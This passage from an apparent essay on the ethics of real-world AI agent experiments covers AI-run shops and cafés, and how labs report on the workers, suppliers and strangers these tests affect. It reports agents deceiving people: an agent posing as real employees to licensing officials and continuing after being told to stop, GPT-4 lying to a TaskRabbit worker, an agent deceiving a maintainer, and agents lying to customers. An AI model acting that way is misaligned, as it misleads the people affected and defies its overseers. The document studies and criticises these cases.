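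The defence also leaves open who should pay. If the café makes AI managers safer for everybody, that is a reason to compensate the baker, who bears part of the burden and benefits no more than anyone else. Andon Labs also gets some of the benefit. Its stated goal in *Andon Labs*, the company's listing by the startup investor Y Combinator, is to build "the Safe Autonomous Organization", so the faults it finds also help it develop its own product.

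It is also uncertain whether the public gains much. *My pitch for the AI Village* concludes that showing people what agents can do is probably good, but also raises the concern that the project may add to the hype around AI and help AI companies. Incidents like the shelf of 6,000 napkins make good newspaper stories whether or not developers learn from them.

### Whether human approval would spoil the test

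Andon Labs' Y Combinator listing says, "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage," and the launch post quoted by blooloop warns that people will eventually be unable to stay in the loop. Human review is still practical in a café as quiet as the one in Stockholm, where one person could probably check the outgoing email in a few minutes, though it may not be at a large company whose agents send more messages in an hour than its staff could read in a week.

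A blocked email still shows what the agent tried to do, but not how a supplier would have reacted. A lab could learn much of that by paying one or two wholesalers to accept whatever the agent sends them. They would know about the test and might be more patient than usual, so the test would be somewhat less realistic.

Reviewers can also influence the agent, as Andon Labs may have done when it nudged Luna to decide about the late worker. If a reviewer discusses drafts with an agent, the test may measure the reviewer's opinion rather than the agent's. A plain yes or no interferes less, and if the lab logs every refusal, readers can see how often reviewers had to stop the agent.

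Willison wants a human to approve any outbound action that affects other people, which is probably too broad. Checking Luna's order for tinned seafood would have protected nobody, because the wholesaler wanted the sale. But a late shift change can leave a worker without childcare. It would be more sensible to require approval only for cancellations, applications to public authorities, changes that staff have not agreed to, and first messages to strangers.

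A short delay could prevent some of the nuisance without any reviewer. If the café's software held each email to a supplier for fifteen minutes, the agent would have time to notice its mistake and might send one "EMERGENCY" message instead of several.

### Workers

People who have worked for these agents disagree about what it is like. ynet's *לראשונה* (2026), a Hebrew news report on the dismissal, quotes workers who called working under an AI "nauseating and disgusting". But a part-time worker told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was the easiest job he had ever had. A barista in Stockholm told a local newspaper that he liked it, partly because his dialect had not been a problem in his interview with Mona, although every delivery worried him. A lab therefore can't assume that because one worker is content, the others are too.

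#### Whether a worker can freely agree

A job offer only adds to a person's options. Someone who accepts it knowing about the AI manager and the study consents about as freely as anyone who takes a shop job. Some applicants badly need the money, but withdrawing the offer wouldn't help them.

Workers find it harder to refuse to take part in a test once they have started the job, because they may have turned down other work and may need the wage for rent. A consent form that the lab hands out in the third month is therefore much weaker evidence of consent than one it hands out with the job offer. Staying in the job is even weaker evidence, because a worker who finds an AI boss nauseating may stay only for the pay.

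The experiment also changes after people have agreed to it. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, published on 2 December 2026, shows a tablet in the San Francisco shop that identifies Luna as Claude Fable 5.2, probably the third model to manage the shop since April. Employees elsewhere don't choose their new managers either, but they usually hear about the change and can tell that the new manager is a different person. Luna's name stays the same when the model changes, so the lab would have to tell the workers.

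#### What the safeguards would repair

A stronger pay guarantee would cover a fixed period, even if the worker leaves or the lab closes the shop. One worker in San Francisco was earning $24 an hour in April. At that rate, twelve weeks of full-time pay would come to $11,520, less than an eighth of the $100,000 that Luna received to start the business.

Either shop could close. Daily Sabah reported in the spring that it was unclear how long the Stockholm experiment would last. The tablet in KQED's photograph shows $26,247.21. If that is how much money the San Francisco shop has left, the shop has lost more than half of what it had in August.

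Workers also need a person to appeal to, and they may not be sure who can dismiss them. Andon Labs has promised human review, but when somebody asked whether Luna could fire employees, the answer on Andon Market's site was "technically yes", with an assurance that it would not do so lightly. A written notice could state who decides on dismissals and who hears appeals. Whoever hears appeals should be outside the team running the experiment, because that team has an interest in letting the agent's decision stand.

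The same person could deal with smaller complaints. Daily Sabah calls Mona's messages outside working hours "a workplace no-no in Sweden". Andon Labs added, in its account of the café's first weeks, that Mona asks the baristas to buy supplies on their way to work with their own credit cards. A barista who does this is lending money for the experiment. The lab could hold messages until the next shift and ban the use of personal cards. It would lose little, because the logs would still record what the agent had asked for.

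Staff should be told about the cameras, and also that the agent monitors them to manage them and that researchers monitoring the agent can read what staff write to it. Andon Labs' promise to monitor every interaction offers reassurance about the agent's behavior, but it also means that a barista's complaint to the agent about a shift becomes research material.

Andon Labs also published details of the dismissed worker's lateness and conduct. Leaving out a name may hide the worker from strangers, but colleagues and regular customers of a shop with two or three employees will know who it is. Workers should be able to read such accounts before publication, correct them and object to personal details that are not needed to support the finding.

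Workers who leave the study should not lose their wage. The lab could let the agent remove somebody from the shop and then offer that person other paid work, or pay them until the guaranteed period ends. It would still see what the agent decided and how, but it would not get a realistic picture of how people behave when an AI can cut off their income. Nobody should have to take part in showing that because they need the money.

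None of these guarantees clearly covers the people who fitted out the shop. According to blooloop, Luna hired gig workers to do the fit-out, including painters it found on Yelp, and paid the painters after they had finished. Andon Labs' promise of guaranteed pay applies to people it formally employs. If the agent's payment link fails after a painter has finished the work, the painter needs a human who will pay the bill.

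### Applicants

Luna invited 20 candidates to phone interviews and made offers to a handful, some after about three minutes, according to Good Morning America. Andon Labs' founders said they only observed. They wanted to see how the agent would hire people by itself, including whether it would tell them it was an AI.

Better data could justify not telling candidates that the interviewer is an AI, but only until the call ends. A recorded announcement at the start would spoil a test of whether the agent discloses this itself, but the lab has its answer once the call is over. Someone could then write to all 20 candidates the same day, explain that an AI had interviewed them and would also be their manager, and let them withdraw.

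In a test of whether an agent can choose good shop staff, even a short delay in telling applicants that it is an AI is hard to defend. In the Philippine experiment, an agent that introduced itself as an AI lost about 5% of its interviews because applicants objected. At that rate, Luna would have lost one candidate in 20, though it might have lost more because its candidates would have had an AI as a boss and not just as an interviewer. But the candidates who would leave on learning this have the strongest reason to want to know.

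Economists who send invented job applications to employers have a better excuse for secrecy. Their studies need it throughout and take only a little of each employer's time, whereas Luna's candidates were deciding whether to take a job.

Rejected candidates deserve the same message. People who are hired will soon find out about the manager, but those the agent rejects may never learn that they took part in a test. With 20 candidates, a person could also review any rejection that an applicant questioned.

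### Customers

The San Francisco shop has had a welcome sign reading "First AI run store!!!", according to Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’*, although the New York Times found nothing on the storefront in April. Such a sign is enough for many purchases, because someone who reads it before paying for a candle can leave without losing anything. Some customers come because of the AI. Kajsa Norin, a customer at the Stockholm café, told AP that it was nice to see what happens "if you push the boundary", and that the drink was good.

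A sign does much less for food safety. A customer who accepts an AI manager has not agreed to eat spoiled tomatoes and can't inspect the kitchen. Emrah Karakaya asked who would be to blame for food poisoning and, Daily Sabah reports, argued more broadly that mistakes can harm people if an AI manager lacks the right organisation around it. In a café, the right organisation means a named person who is responsible for the food and can overrule the agent or close the kitchen.

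It also does little for customers who pay in advance. Andon Labs reported that one customer paid Mona 9,000 kronor for 300 QR codes to give away, each good for one coffee. If the café shuts down before all the codes are used, people won't be able to redeem the rest. A lab that lets its agent sell prepaid credit should promise to honour or refund it.

People who talk to the agent also need to know that the company's researchers may study the conversation. The tablet in the San Francisco shop names the model and invites customers to press a button for "a quick call", and one more line on it could tell them this. They would then learn it when it affected them, whereas they could miss a sign at the door.

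### Small burdens spread over many people

Suppose an AI agent sends 300 emails to strangers, and each takes two minutes to read and deal with. Together, the recipients lose ten hours.

If every email goes to a different person, nobody loses more than two minutes. Asking for consent first would make little sense, because the request would itself be an unsolicited email that takes about as long to read. The sender still owes recipients honesty about who is writing and why, and an easy way to refuse further messages. A limit on the total number of emails is also reasonable, because the sender would otherwise have little reason to stop at 300.

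If all 300 emails go to one clerk, the total is still ten hours, but that clerk loses more than a working day. The lab should ask beforehand and offer to pay. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), argued that we should compare individuals' complaints and not simply add up small losses across many people. By that standard, the clerk has a much stronger complaint than any of the 300 people who each lose two minutes.

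Looking only at individuals can hide the harm that many small acts do together. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each add an imperceptible amount of pain to each of a thousand victims. Together they cause agony, though none of them makes any victim noticeably worse off. The burden of email is far less serious but can build up in the same way. If 1,000 labs each wrote once to the same 300 charities, each charity would lose about 33 hours, even if no lab took more than two minutes of its time.

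Tom's Guide's *‘This isn’t a Turing test scenario’* reports several cases of AI agents already sending such messages to the researchers who study them. The novelist Robin Sloan complains that AI-written promotional emails that refer in detail to the recipient's own work "pee in the pool", meaning that they make it harder for sincere people to get a hearing. The ten hours don't include this harm, because it falls on other people, such as a student whose genuine letter of admiration goes unread.

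Suppose the agent has invented most of the addresses and only 60 of the 300 emails arrive. The loss falls to two hours, so the lab has less to apologise for. But the lab was just as careless if it did not know which addresses were real. In AI Village, invented addresses kept emails from reaching strangers until a newer model began finding real addresses.

| What happens | Total time lost | Most that one person loses | What the lab owes |
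|---|---|---|---|
| 300 people get one email each | 10 hours | 2 minutes | Notice, a way to refuse more, and a cap |
| One person gets all 300 | 10 hours | 10 hours | Consent beforehand, and payment |
| Only 60 of the 300 arrive | 2 hours | 2 minutes | The same precautions as if all had arrived |
| 1,000 labs each email the same 300 people | 10,000 hours | 33 hours | A cap that the labs share |

It makes more sense to pay the few people who lose an hour or more than to pay everyone. Paying everyone would be affordable. At $30 an hour, two minutes are worth $1, so the whole batch would cost $300, less than half the price of one simulated year of Vending-Bench 2 with GPT-6 Astra. But most people would spend longer claiming the dollar than they spent on the email.

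Requiring human approval would shift some of the burden from strangers to the lab, but only if reviewers were willing to reject emails. At a minute per email, checking all 300 would take the lab five hours. If the reviewer stopped four out of five, strangers would lose two hours instead of ten. If the reviewer approved everything, strangers would still lose ten hours and the lab's five would be wasted.

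The two-minute average can also mislead, because some people lose much more. Some recipients of the Princeton team's emails about privacy law paid for a lawyer. A lab can prevent much of this harm by forbidding its agents to mention legal deadlines or invent emergencies.

#### Suppliers and officials

Suppliers who learn from the first email that they are dealing with an AI in a test can decide whether they want the business. If the agent's mistakes then waste a morning of their time, the lab should pay them for it without waiting for an invoice.

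The lab should reduce the work it causes a police clerk rather than pay for the lost time, because payment would look like a bribe. Before Mona applied for outdoor seating, a person could have walked outside and compared the sketch with the street. Putting that person's name on the application would also have given the police someone to call with questions.

### What an experiment adds to bad management

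Human managers also order too many napkins and send panicky emails, and they don't ask the baker's permission first. Defenders of the café are right that such nuisances are a normal part of business. A baker who tolerates a disorganised human customer has no obvious reason to hold an AI-run café to a higher standard over one bad order.

But an experimenter can gain from mistakes that an ordinary owner would want to stop. The Next Web describes Andon Labs as a company "whose product is watching agents fail". A mistake gives the company a finding and often some publicity, so it has less incentive than an ordinary customer to prevent mistakes that harm suppliers.

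The lab also knows more than a careless owner would. Andon Labs' 2025 safety report lists scamming customers and sending inappropriate emails among the misbehaviour the lab looks for. An owner who never reads the agent's outbox can plead ignorance, but a lab that reads it, sees the same problem every week and lets it continue for the sake of the experiment has chosen to burden the supplier.

Close monitoring can also benefit suppliers. Someone at Andon Labs stopped an email to MIT that an inattentive shop owner might have let through. A baker could easily be better off supplying a well-run experiment than supplying a café whose owner bought the same agent and stopped monitoring it.

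### Duties by group

This section combines the preceding arguments into a set of duties, which no regulator or professional body has adopted. They are listed roughly from most to least demanding.

| Group | Before contact or agreement | During the test | When something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Consent to the study, separate from the job contract; notice of who watches and reads what | No messages outside shifts; no use of their own money; notice when the model changes | Appeal to a person outside the research team; pay for a fixed period if they leave or the test ends |
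| Gig workers | Notice that an AI is hiring them, and a human contact | Clear terms in writing | Prompt payment by the lab if the agent fails to pay |
| Applicants | Notice of the AI interviewer and manager, normally before the interview and always before they accept a job | A human contact for questions | Human review of a rejection on request |
| Officials | A person checks and signs each application | One application at a time | A person answers queries and makes corrections |
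| Suppliers | Notice of the AI and the test in the first message | Human approval of cancellations and urgent changes | Payment for substantial lost time |
| Strangers | Human approval of the first message, and a cap on the total | An AI label and a way to refuse more | An apology, and payment for any serious loss |
| Customers | A sign that they see before paying; separate notice if researchers study calls | A named person responsible for safety | Refunds from a person |

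These are starting points, because some people in a group can have much more at stake than others. A bakery that sells a third of its bread to the café depends on the agent almost as much as an employee does, and should get a similar guarantee in case the experiment ends early. An artist with unsold bowls on the shop's shelves should be able to take them back at any time.

The duties to strangers are also enough only when the message is honest and the recipient can ignore it. The AI Security Institute's agent tried to deceive a software maintainer, and an AI label and a way to refuse more messages would not have made that acceptable. In a test like that, the lab's duty is to make sure the agent can't reach the maintainer at all.

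## How companies and test bodies report these deployments

Outsiders can judge how a lab treated workers, suppliers and strangers only if the lab publishes the relevant facts. These include who dealt with the agent, how many people did, what the lab told them and whether anyone reviewed the ethics of the test. The lab should also report how often staff stepped in, what harm or complaints followed, what would have ended the test and who paid for the test. Publishing full logs rather than selected excerpts lets readers check all this for themselves.

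### Four reports against one list

The table applies this list to four documents: Anthropic's June 2025 post on Project Vend, its December post on the second phase, Andon Labs' August 2025 safety report, and AISI's post disclosing its July 2026 incident. "Not stated" means only that the document doesn't mention an item; the lab may still have done it. The last column covers only AISI's post, not the longer technical report it also published.

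| Question | Project Vend, first month | Project Vend, second phase | Seven office machines | July 2026 cyber test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who dealt with the agent? | Anthropic staff; number not stated | Anthropic staff in three cities and Wall Street Journal reporters; numbers not stated | More than 500 users | A software maintainer, GitHub users and others; number not stated |
| What did the tester tell them? | Not stated | Reporters got the shop in order to test it; otherwise not stated | Not stated | GitHub users and others got notices afterwards; contents not stated |
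| Ethics review | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| How often did staff step in? | Not stated | "A great deal of human support"; no count | "Regular intervention"; no count | They ended every run within about an hour of the alert |
| Harms and complaints | Lost money and baffled staff; complaints not stated | Mishandled requests; complaints not stated | False answers to customers; complaints not stated | No real-world harm found; complaints not stated |
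| Rule for ending the test | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who paid? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Logs or excerpts? | Excerpts and part of the instructions | Excerpts and sales charts | Eight shortened, anonymised examples | Summaries of the four most significant behaviours |

None of the four documents mentions an ethics review, an omission that matters more for some tests than others. Someone who buys a snack from a fridge at work faces little risk. AISI's agents pressured a stranger, but AISI had not planned for them to contact anybody, so a review before the test might also have missed the danger. A rule to stop the test as soon as an agent wrote to an outsider would probably have helped more, but it would have required live monitoring.

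Anthropic reported its agents' decisions more precisely than its staff's interventions. Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive, turned down more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Staff and partners sometimes had to rescue the agents from "sticky situations with customers", but Anthropic did not say how often. Two shops could each make $500 in a month and have the same sales chart even if one needed two rescues and the other sixty, but only the first would be close to running itself.

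AISI's figures are the clearest of the four, with 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. But they don't show how many people were affected, since one action might be a message to a single maintainer and another might leave a file where several people could open it. AISI could have added the minimum number of people the agents contacted, even if nobody can know how many others came across what the agents left behind.

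The instructions Anthropic published for the first shop have placeholders instead of the starting balance and the hourly fee for Andon Labs' labour. Without the fee, a reader can't work out how much of the shop's loss came from paying people to stock the fridge.

Andon Labs cut messages it considered irrelevant from its examples, so readers have to trust its judgement. To its credit, it left in its founders' questions, so readers can see that some of the agents' lies followed leading questions.

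### Andon Labs' later posts and AI Village's logs

Andon Labs' 2026 posts on the shop and the café cover more kinds of people than its safety report did, because the agents dealt with more kinds of people. AI Village publishes its agents' activity as they work. The next table compares what each has made public on the list items where they differ most.

| Question | Andon Labs' posts on the shop and café | AI Village's site and logs |
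|---|---|---|
| Who dealt with the agent? | Staff, applicants, customers, suppliers and officials | Viewers, and strangers who received emails |
| What did they know? | Some applicants did not know that the interviewer was an AI | The email to Rob Pike named an AI as its sender and warned that replies could become public |
| How often did staff step in? | Individual cases, such as the "nudge" before the dismissal | One to four steering messages a week |
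| Harms and complaints | Urgent emails to suppliers, a lost job, emails under false names | Errors in most of about 300 emails; an apparent misjudgement about what strangers would welcome |
| Logs or excerpts? | Excerpts and anecdotes | Logs that outsiders can search |

The emails under false names went to Stockholm's alcohol licensing officials. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Mona posed as an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that the officials would answer a human faster. Staff told it to stop, but it then posed as another employee.

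An agent deceived a public authority, used real people's names to do so and ignored an instruction to stop, which is more serious than the 6,000 napkins. Andon Labs deserves credit for publishing this, since the officials could hardly have discovered it from the emails. A complete account would also cover whether anyone later told the officials that an agent had written to them, and what replaced the failed instruction.

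The post about the dismissal in San Francisco is harder to judge because its subject is one worker and its publisher is that worker's employer. Barmann quotes Andon Labs as writing, "Put yourself in Luna's shoes," before it asks how long the reader would put up with an employee who is always late. According to the post, Luna approved a snack run on the company card and then cancelled it, but the worker went anyway. The worker might remember the cancellation differently. An employer that publishes a story like this should include the worker's reply or report that the worker declined to give one.

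Andon Labs included some details that a company writing only for publicity would leave out, since they undercut the story of a manager learning to be firm. It called the dismissal "a single event", in a passage quoted by The Star. It also disclosed that Luna was then quick to recommend a replacement who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview.

Companies should be equally open about pay. In April, SFist, the local news site that Barmann writes for, said in a headline that the AI manager was paying female employees less. With only two or three staff, differences in experience or job might explain a gap. But pay is one of the first things to check when an AI sets wages, and readers could check it if the company published a short list of jobs, hours and hourly rates with the staff's agreement.

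It is also unclear whether anyone besides Andon Labs is paying for the shop. Axios called it "Anthropic-backed", which might mean that Anthropic gave money or only that Luna runs on Anthropic's model. The difference matters because a developer that pays for a test of its own model has an interest in the result. Tuutti reports that in Stockholm, the fees for running Mona's model match or exceed the café's sales on many days. Whoever covers the café's other costs can presumably decide when it closes.

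AI Village's logs let outsiders check what happened, as Willison did with the email to Pike. Nobody outside Andon Labs can check Mona's "EMERGENCY" emails in this way, and when Andon Market was asked for logs, it gave examples instead.

Full logs, though, may contain the words of people who never chose to publish anything. AI Village could remove outsiders' names and messages from the public version and let approved researchers see the full logs. Some events would be harder to follow, but readers could still inspect the agents' behaviour.

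The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an incident database, but it can't fill these gaps because software compiles it from news reports. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists false statements and surveillance of staff among the problems at the San Francisco store. The OECD's later *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026) gives financial harm to the store as the first reason for its "incident" label. That is an odd priority, since the worker lost a job, while the store's owner chose to risk the money.

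### System cards

Developers publish a system card, also called a model card or model report, with many of their new models. It describes the model's abilities and the tests behind the developer's safety claims. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) both give scores on Vending-Bench 2, in which the model runs a simulated shop with no real customers or suppliers.

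A system card has also covered real incidents. Anthropic raised its risk estimate in September 2026 because of that summer's cybersecurity incidents, which were accidents, not planned field deployments. Anthropic's post on the second phase of Project Vend compares the agents' overnight talk of "eternal transcendence" to a pattern described in the Claude 4 system card.

OpenAI's March 2023 card for GPT-4 shows how little such a document may include about a person affected by a test. The Alignment Research Center, an outside evaluator, tested whether the model could get help from people. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA. When the worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The card recounts the lie as evidence about the model but does not state whether anyone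 later told the worker the truth.

Some tests in system cards use people as participants. Anthropic's Claude 4 report, for example, described a controlled trial of how much AI helps people plan to acquire biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, point out that such a trial is less useful if outsiders can't examine its methods. They also found little consistency in how much detail developers' reports give about tests.

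### What reporting standards ask about people

To fix this, McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts and proposed STREAM, a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It does not cover the quality of the test itself. Under it, the developer should report the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the number of runs, the uncertainty in the scores and any important disagreement about what the results mean.

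The checklist's criteria cover people in two roles. If experts grade the model's answers, the report should describe who they are and how often they agree. If the developer compares the model with people, it should explain how it recruited them and how they performed. Neither role fits a baker who receives an agent's emails, which is understandable because benchmarks don't involve contacting outsiders.

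Several of STREAM's questions would still improve a report on a shop. A dated list of versions would settle which models have run as Luna. News reports differ on this, and the OECD's April entry mentions models from both Anthropic and Google. STREAM also lets a developer withhold dangerous details from the public if an independent body sees them and publishes a statement. A shop could protect a worker's privacy in the same way, by having someone outside the company read the attendance record and confirm that the published account is fair.

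Canada's AI Safety Institute has issued guidance on evaluations of all kinds. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators explain a test's purpose, methods, settings and limits. It also recommends that they give the range within which a score might fall if they repeated the test. For example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly might plausibly score between 74% and 89% on similar questions.

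The guidance also recommends that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, including their relationship with the developer. It distinguishes three audiences who need different amounts of detail: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers. None of its recommendations concerns the people a test affects, who would be a fourth audience. The licensing officials in Stockholm, for example, need to know which emails came from an AI.

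Academic conferences give more attention to the people in a study. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has a checklist on which authors state whether their paper describes the risks to participants, whether they disclosed those risks and whether a review board approved the work. The checklist also covers participants' instructions and pay. USENIX Security, a computer security conference, asks authors to consider effects on everyone with a stake in the research. That would include a maintainer who has to deal with malicious code but was never a participant.

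| Standard | What it was written for | What it asks about people |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities | Who graded the answers, and whom the model was compared with |
| Canadian guidance | AI evaluations in general | Instructions to human graders, and the evaluator's ties to the developer |
| NeurIPS checklist | Machine learning papers | Participants' instructions and pay, the risks to them, and ethics approval |
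| USENIX Security rules | Computer security papers | Effects on participants and on others with a stake |

The conferences can enforce their rules only on authors who submit papers, so a company that describes its café in a blog post doesn't have to fill in either conference's forms. The ethics appendix that some economists have proposed for their own papers would suit a café better than STREAM because it covers harm to people outside the study, but it too depends on a journal or an author choosing to use it.

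### A small study that disclosed more

Disclosure does not require a review board or a large staff. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested three ways for people to control an AI assistant. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Each received $10 for about 11 minutes.

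Yan writes that the study had no formal ethics review because the research environment had no access to a review board. The study was independently funded and had no backing from an institution or employer. Before consenting, participants read that the study was about working with an AI assistant and would record their answers without names or contact details. They could leave by closing the page, and the simulated assistant could not access any real account.

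Those few sentences cover most of the list at the start of this section. A reader who thinks Yan should have found a board anyway has the facts to argue that. The risk to participants was also far lower than in a job with an AI manager. A company that can give an agent $100,000 has less excuse for skipping review, because it can pay a commercial board to review the study.

Yan also disclosed a weakness in the method. After randomly assigning people to the three groups, Yan recruited more people for only one group to even up the numbers. Yan reports the results for the original random sample as well.

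The findings matter for reports on AI-run shops too. Participants who had to approve every action individually still approved 40% of the requests that went beyond the task. Those who had first written their own rules mostly chose to have the assistant ask them each time, and they approved 67% of its requests that went beyond the task. A lab's statement that a person approves purchases or emails is therefore little reassurance unless the lab also reports how many requests that person refused. Andon Labs reported that a reviewer stopped an email to MIT, but that refusal is hard to interpret without knowing how many emails were reviewed.

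A lab's reviewers may be stricter than participants in a short simulation, who have less to lose than a lab whose agent might embarrass it. Finding out would require the reviewers' counts of approvals and refusals.

### When failure is good publicity

Andon Labs has both a commercial interest in AI safety and a stated belief in its importance, and the two motives are compatible. One of its founders wrote an essay, based on a talk about running a safety startup, that includes the heading "AI Safety is a problem and people pay to solve problems." The founder also argues in the essay that AI may well threaten humanity's existence.

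Andon Labs is small, with a team of ten on its Y Combinator page, so worldwide newspaper coverage is worth a great deal to it. A successful agent would also help, because the company wants to build organisations that run without people. In September, Slashdot reported that it was "opening up the platform", which may eventually give it more to sell. The company benefits least from an agent that runs a shop passably, makes a few small mistakes and is not newsworthy.

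Readers can trust Andon Labs more about its agents' conduct than about its own. The usual worry about companies that report on their own safety is that they will hide their products' failures. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured data on the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for years. Andon Labs has a reason to publish its agents' failures, but it also has the usual reasons to play down its own mistakes, such as stepping in too late or ignoring a supplier's complaint.

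Publicity also changes the story as it spreads. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that people reviewed and carried out the dismissal, but its headline omits this. PYMNTS described the café's business as booming in a headline published months before sales fell below ten purchases on most days. AP's story about the café, republished by PBS, mentions an agent that promised customers refunds and never paid them. AP noted that this happened in a simulation, but a hurried reader could easily think the customers were real.

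Barmann admitted that by covering the dismissal, SFist was doing what Andon Labs wanted. He considered the shop a stunt, but thought it might also show how ordinary businesses will soon work. That possibility seems a fair reason to cover it, provided journalists also ask for the figures the company has not volunteered.

The benefits of publishing failures outweigh the concern that companies do it for publicity. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic was led to search its own records and found incidents that two of the affected organisations had not noticed. If critics treated every disclosure as a marketing trick, companies would have less reason to disclose failures, and the people affected would find out later.

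A lab could keep the benefits and reduce the bias by deciding what to report before it knows the results. Yan registered the main outcomes and the planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to drop an inconvenient result. A shop could likewise announce on opening day that it will publish the same figures every month: staff interventions, refused emails, complaints, refunds, and people hired and dismissed. It could still tell the story of the napkins, and readers could use the figures to check whether that week was unusual. Much of the counting would be easy, because the agents' messages are already in the logs.
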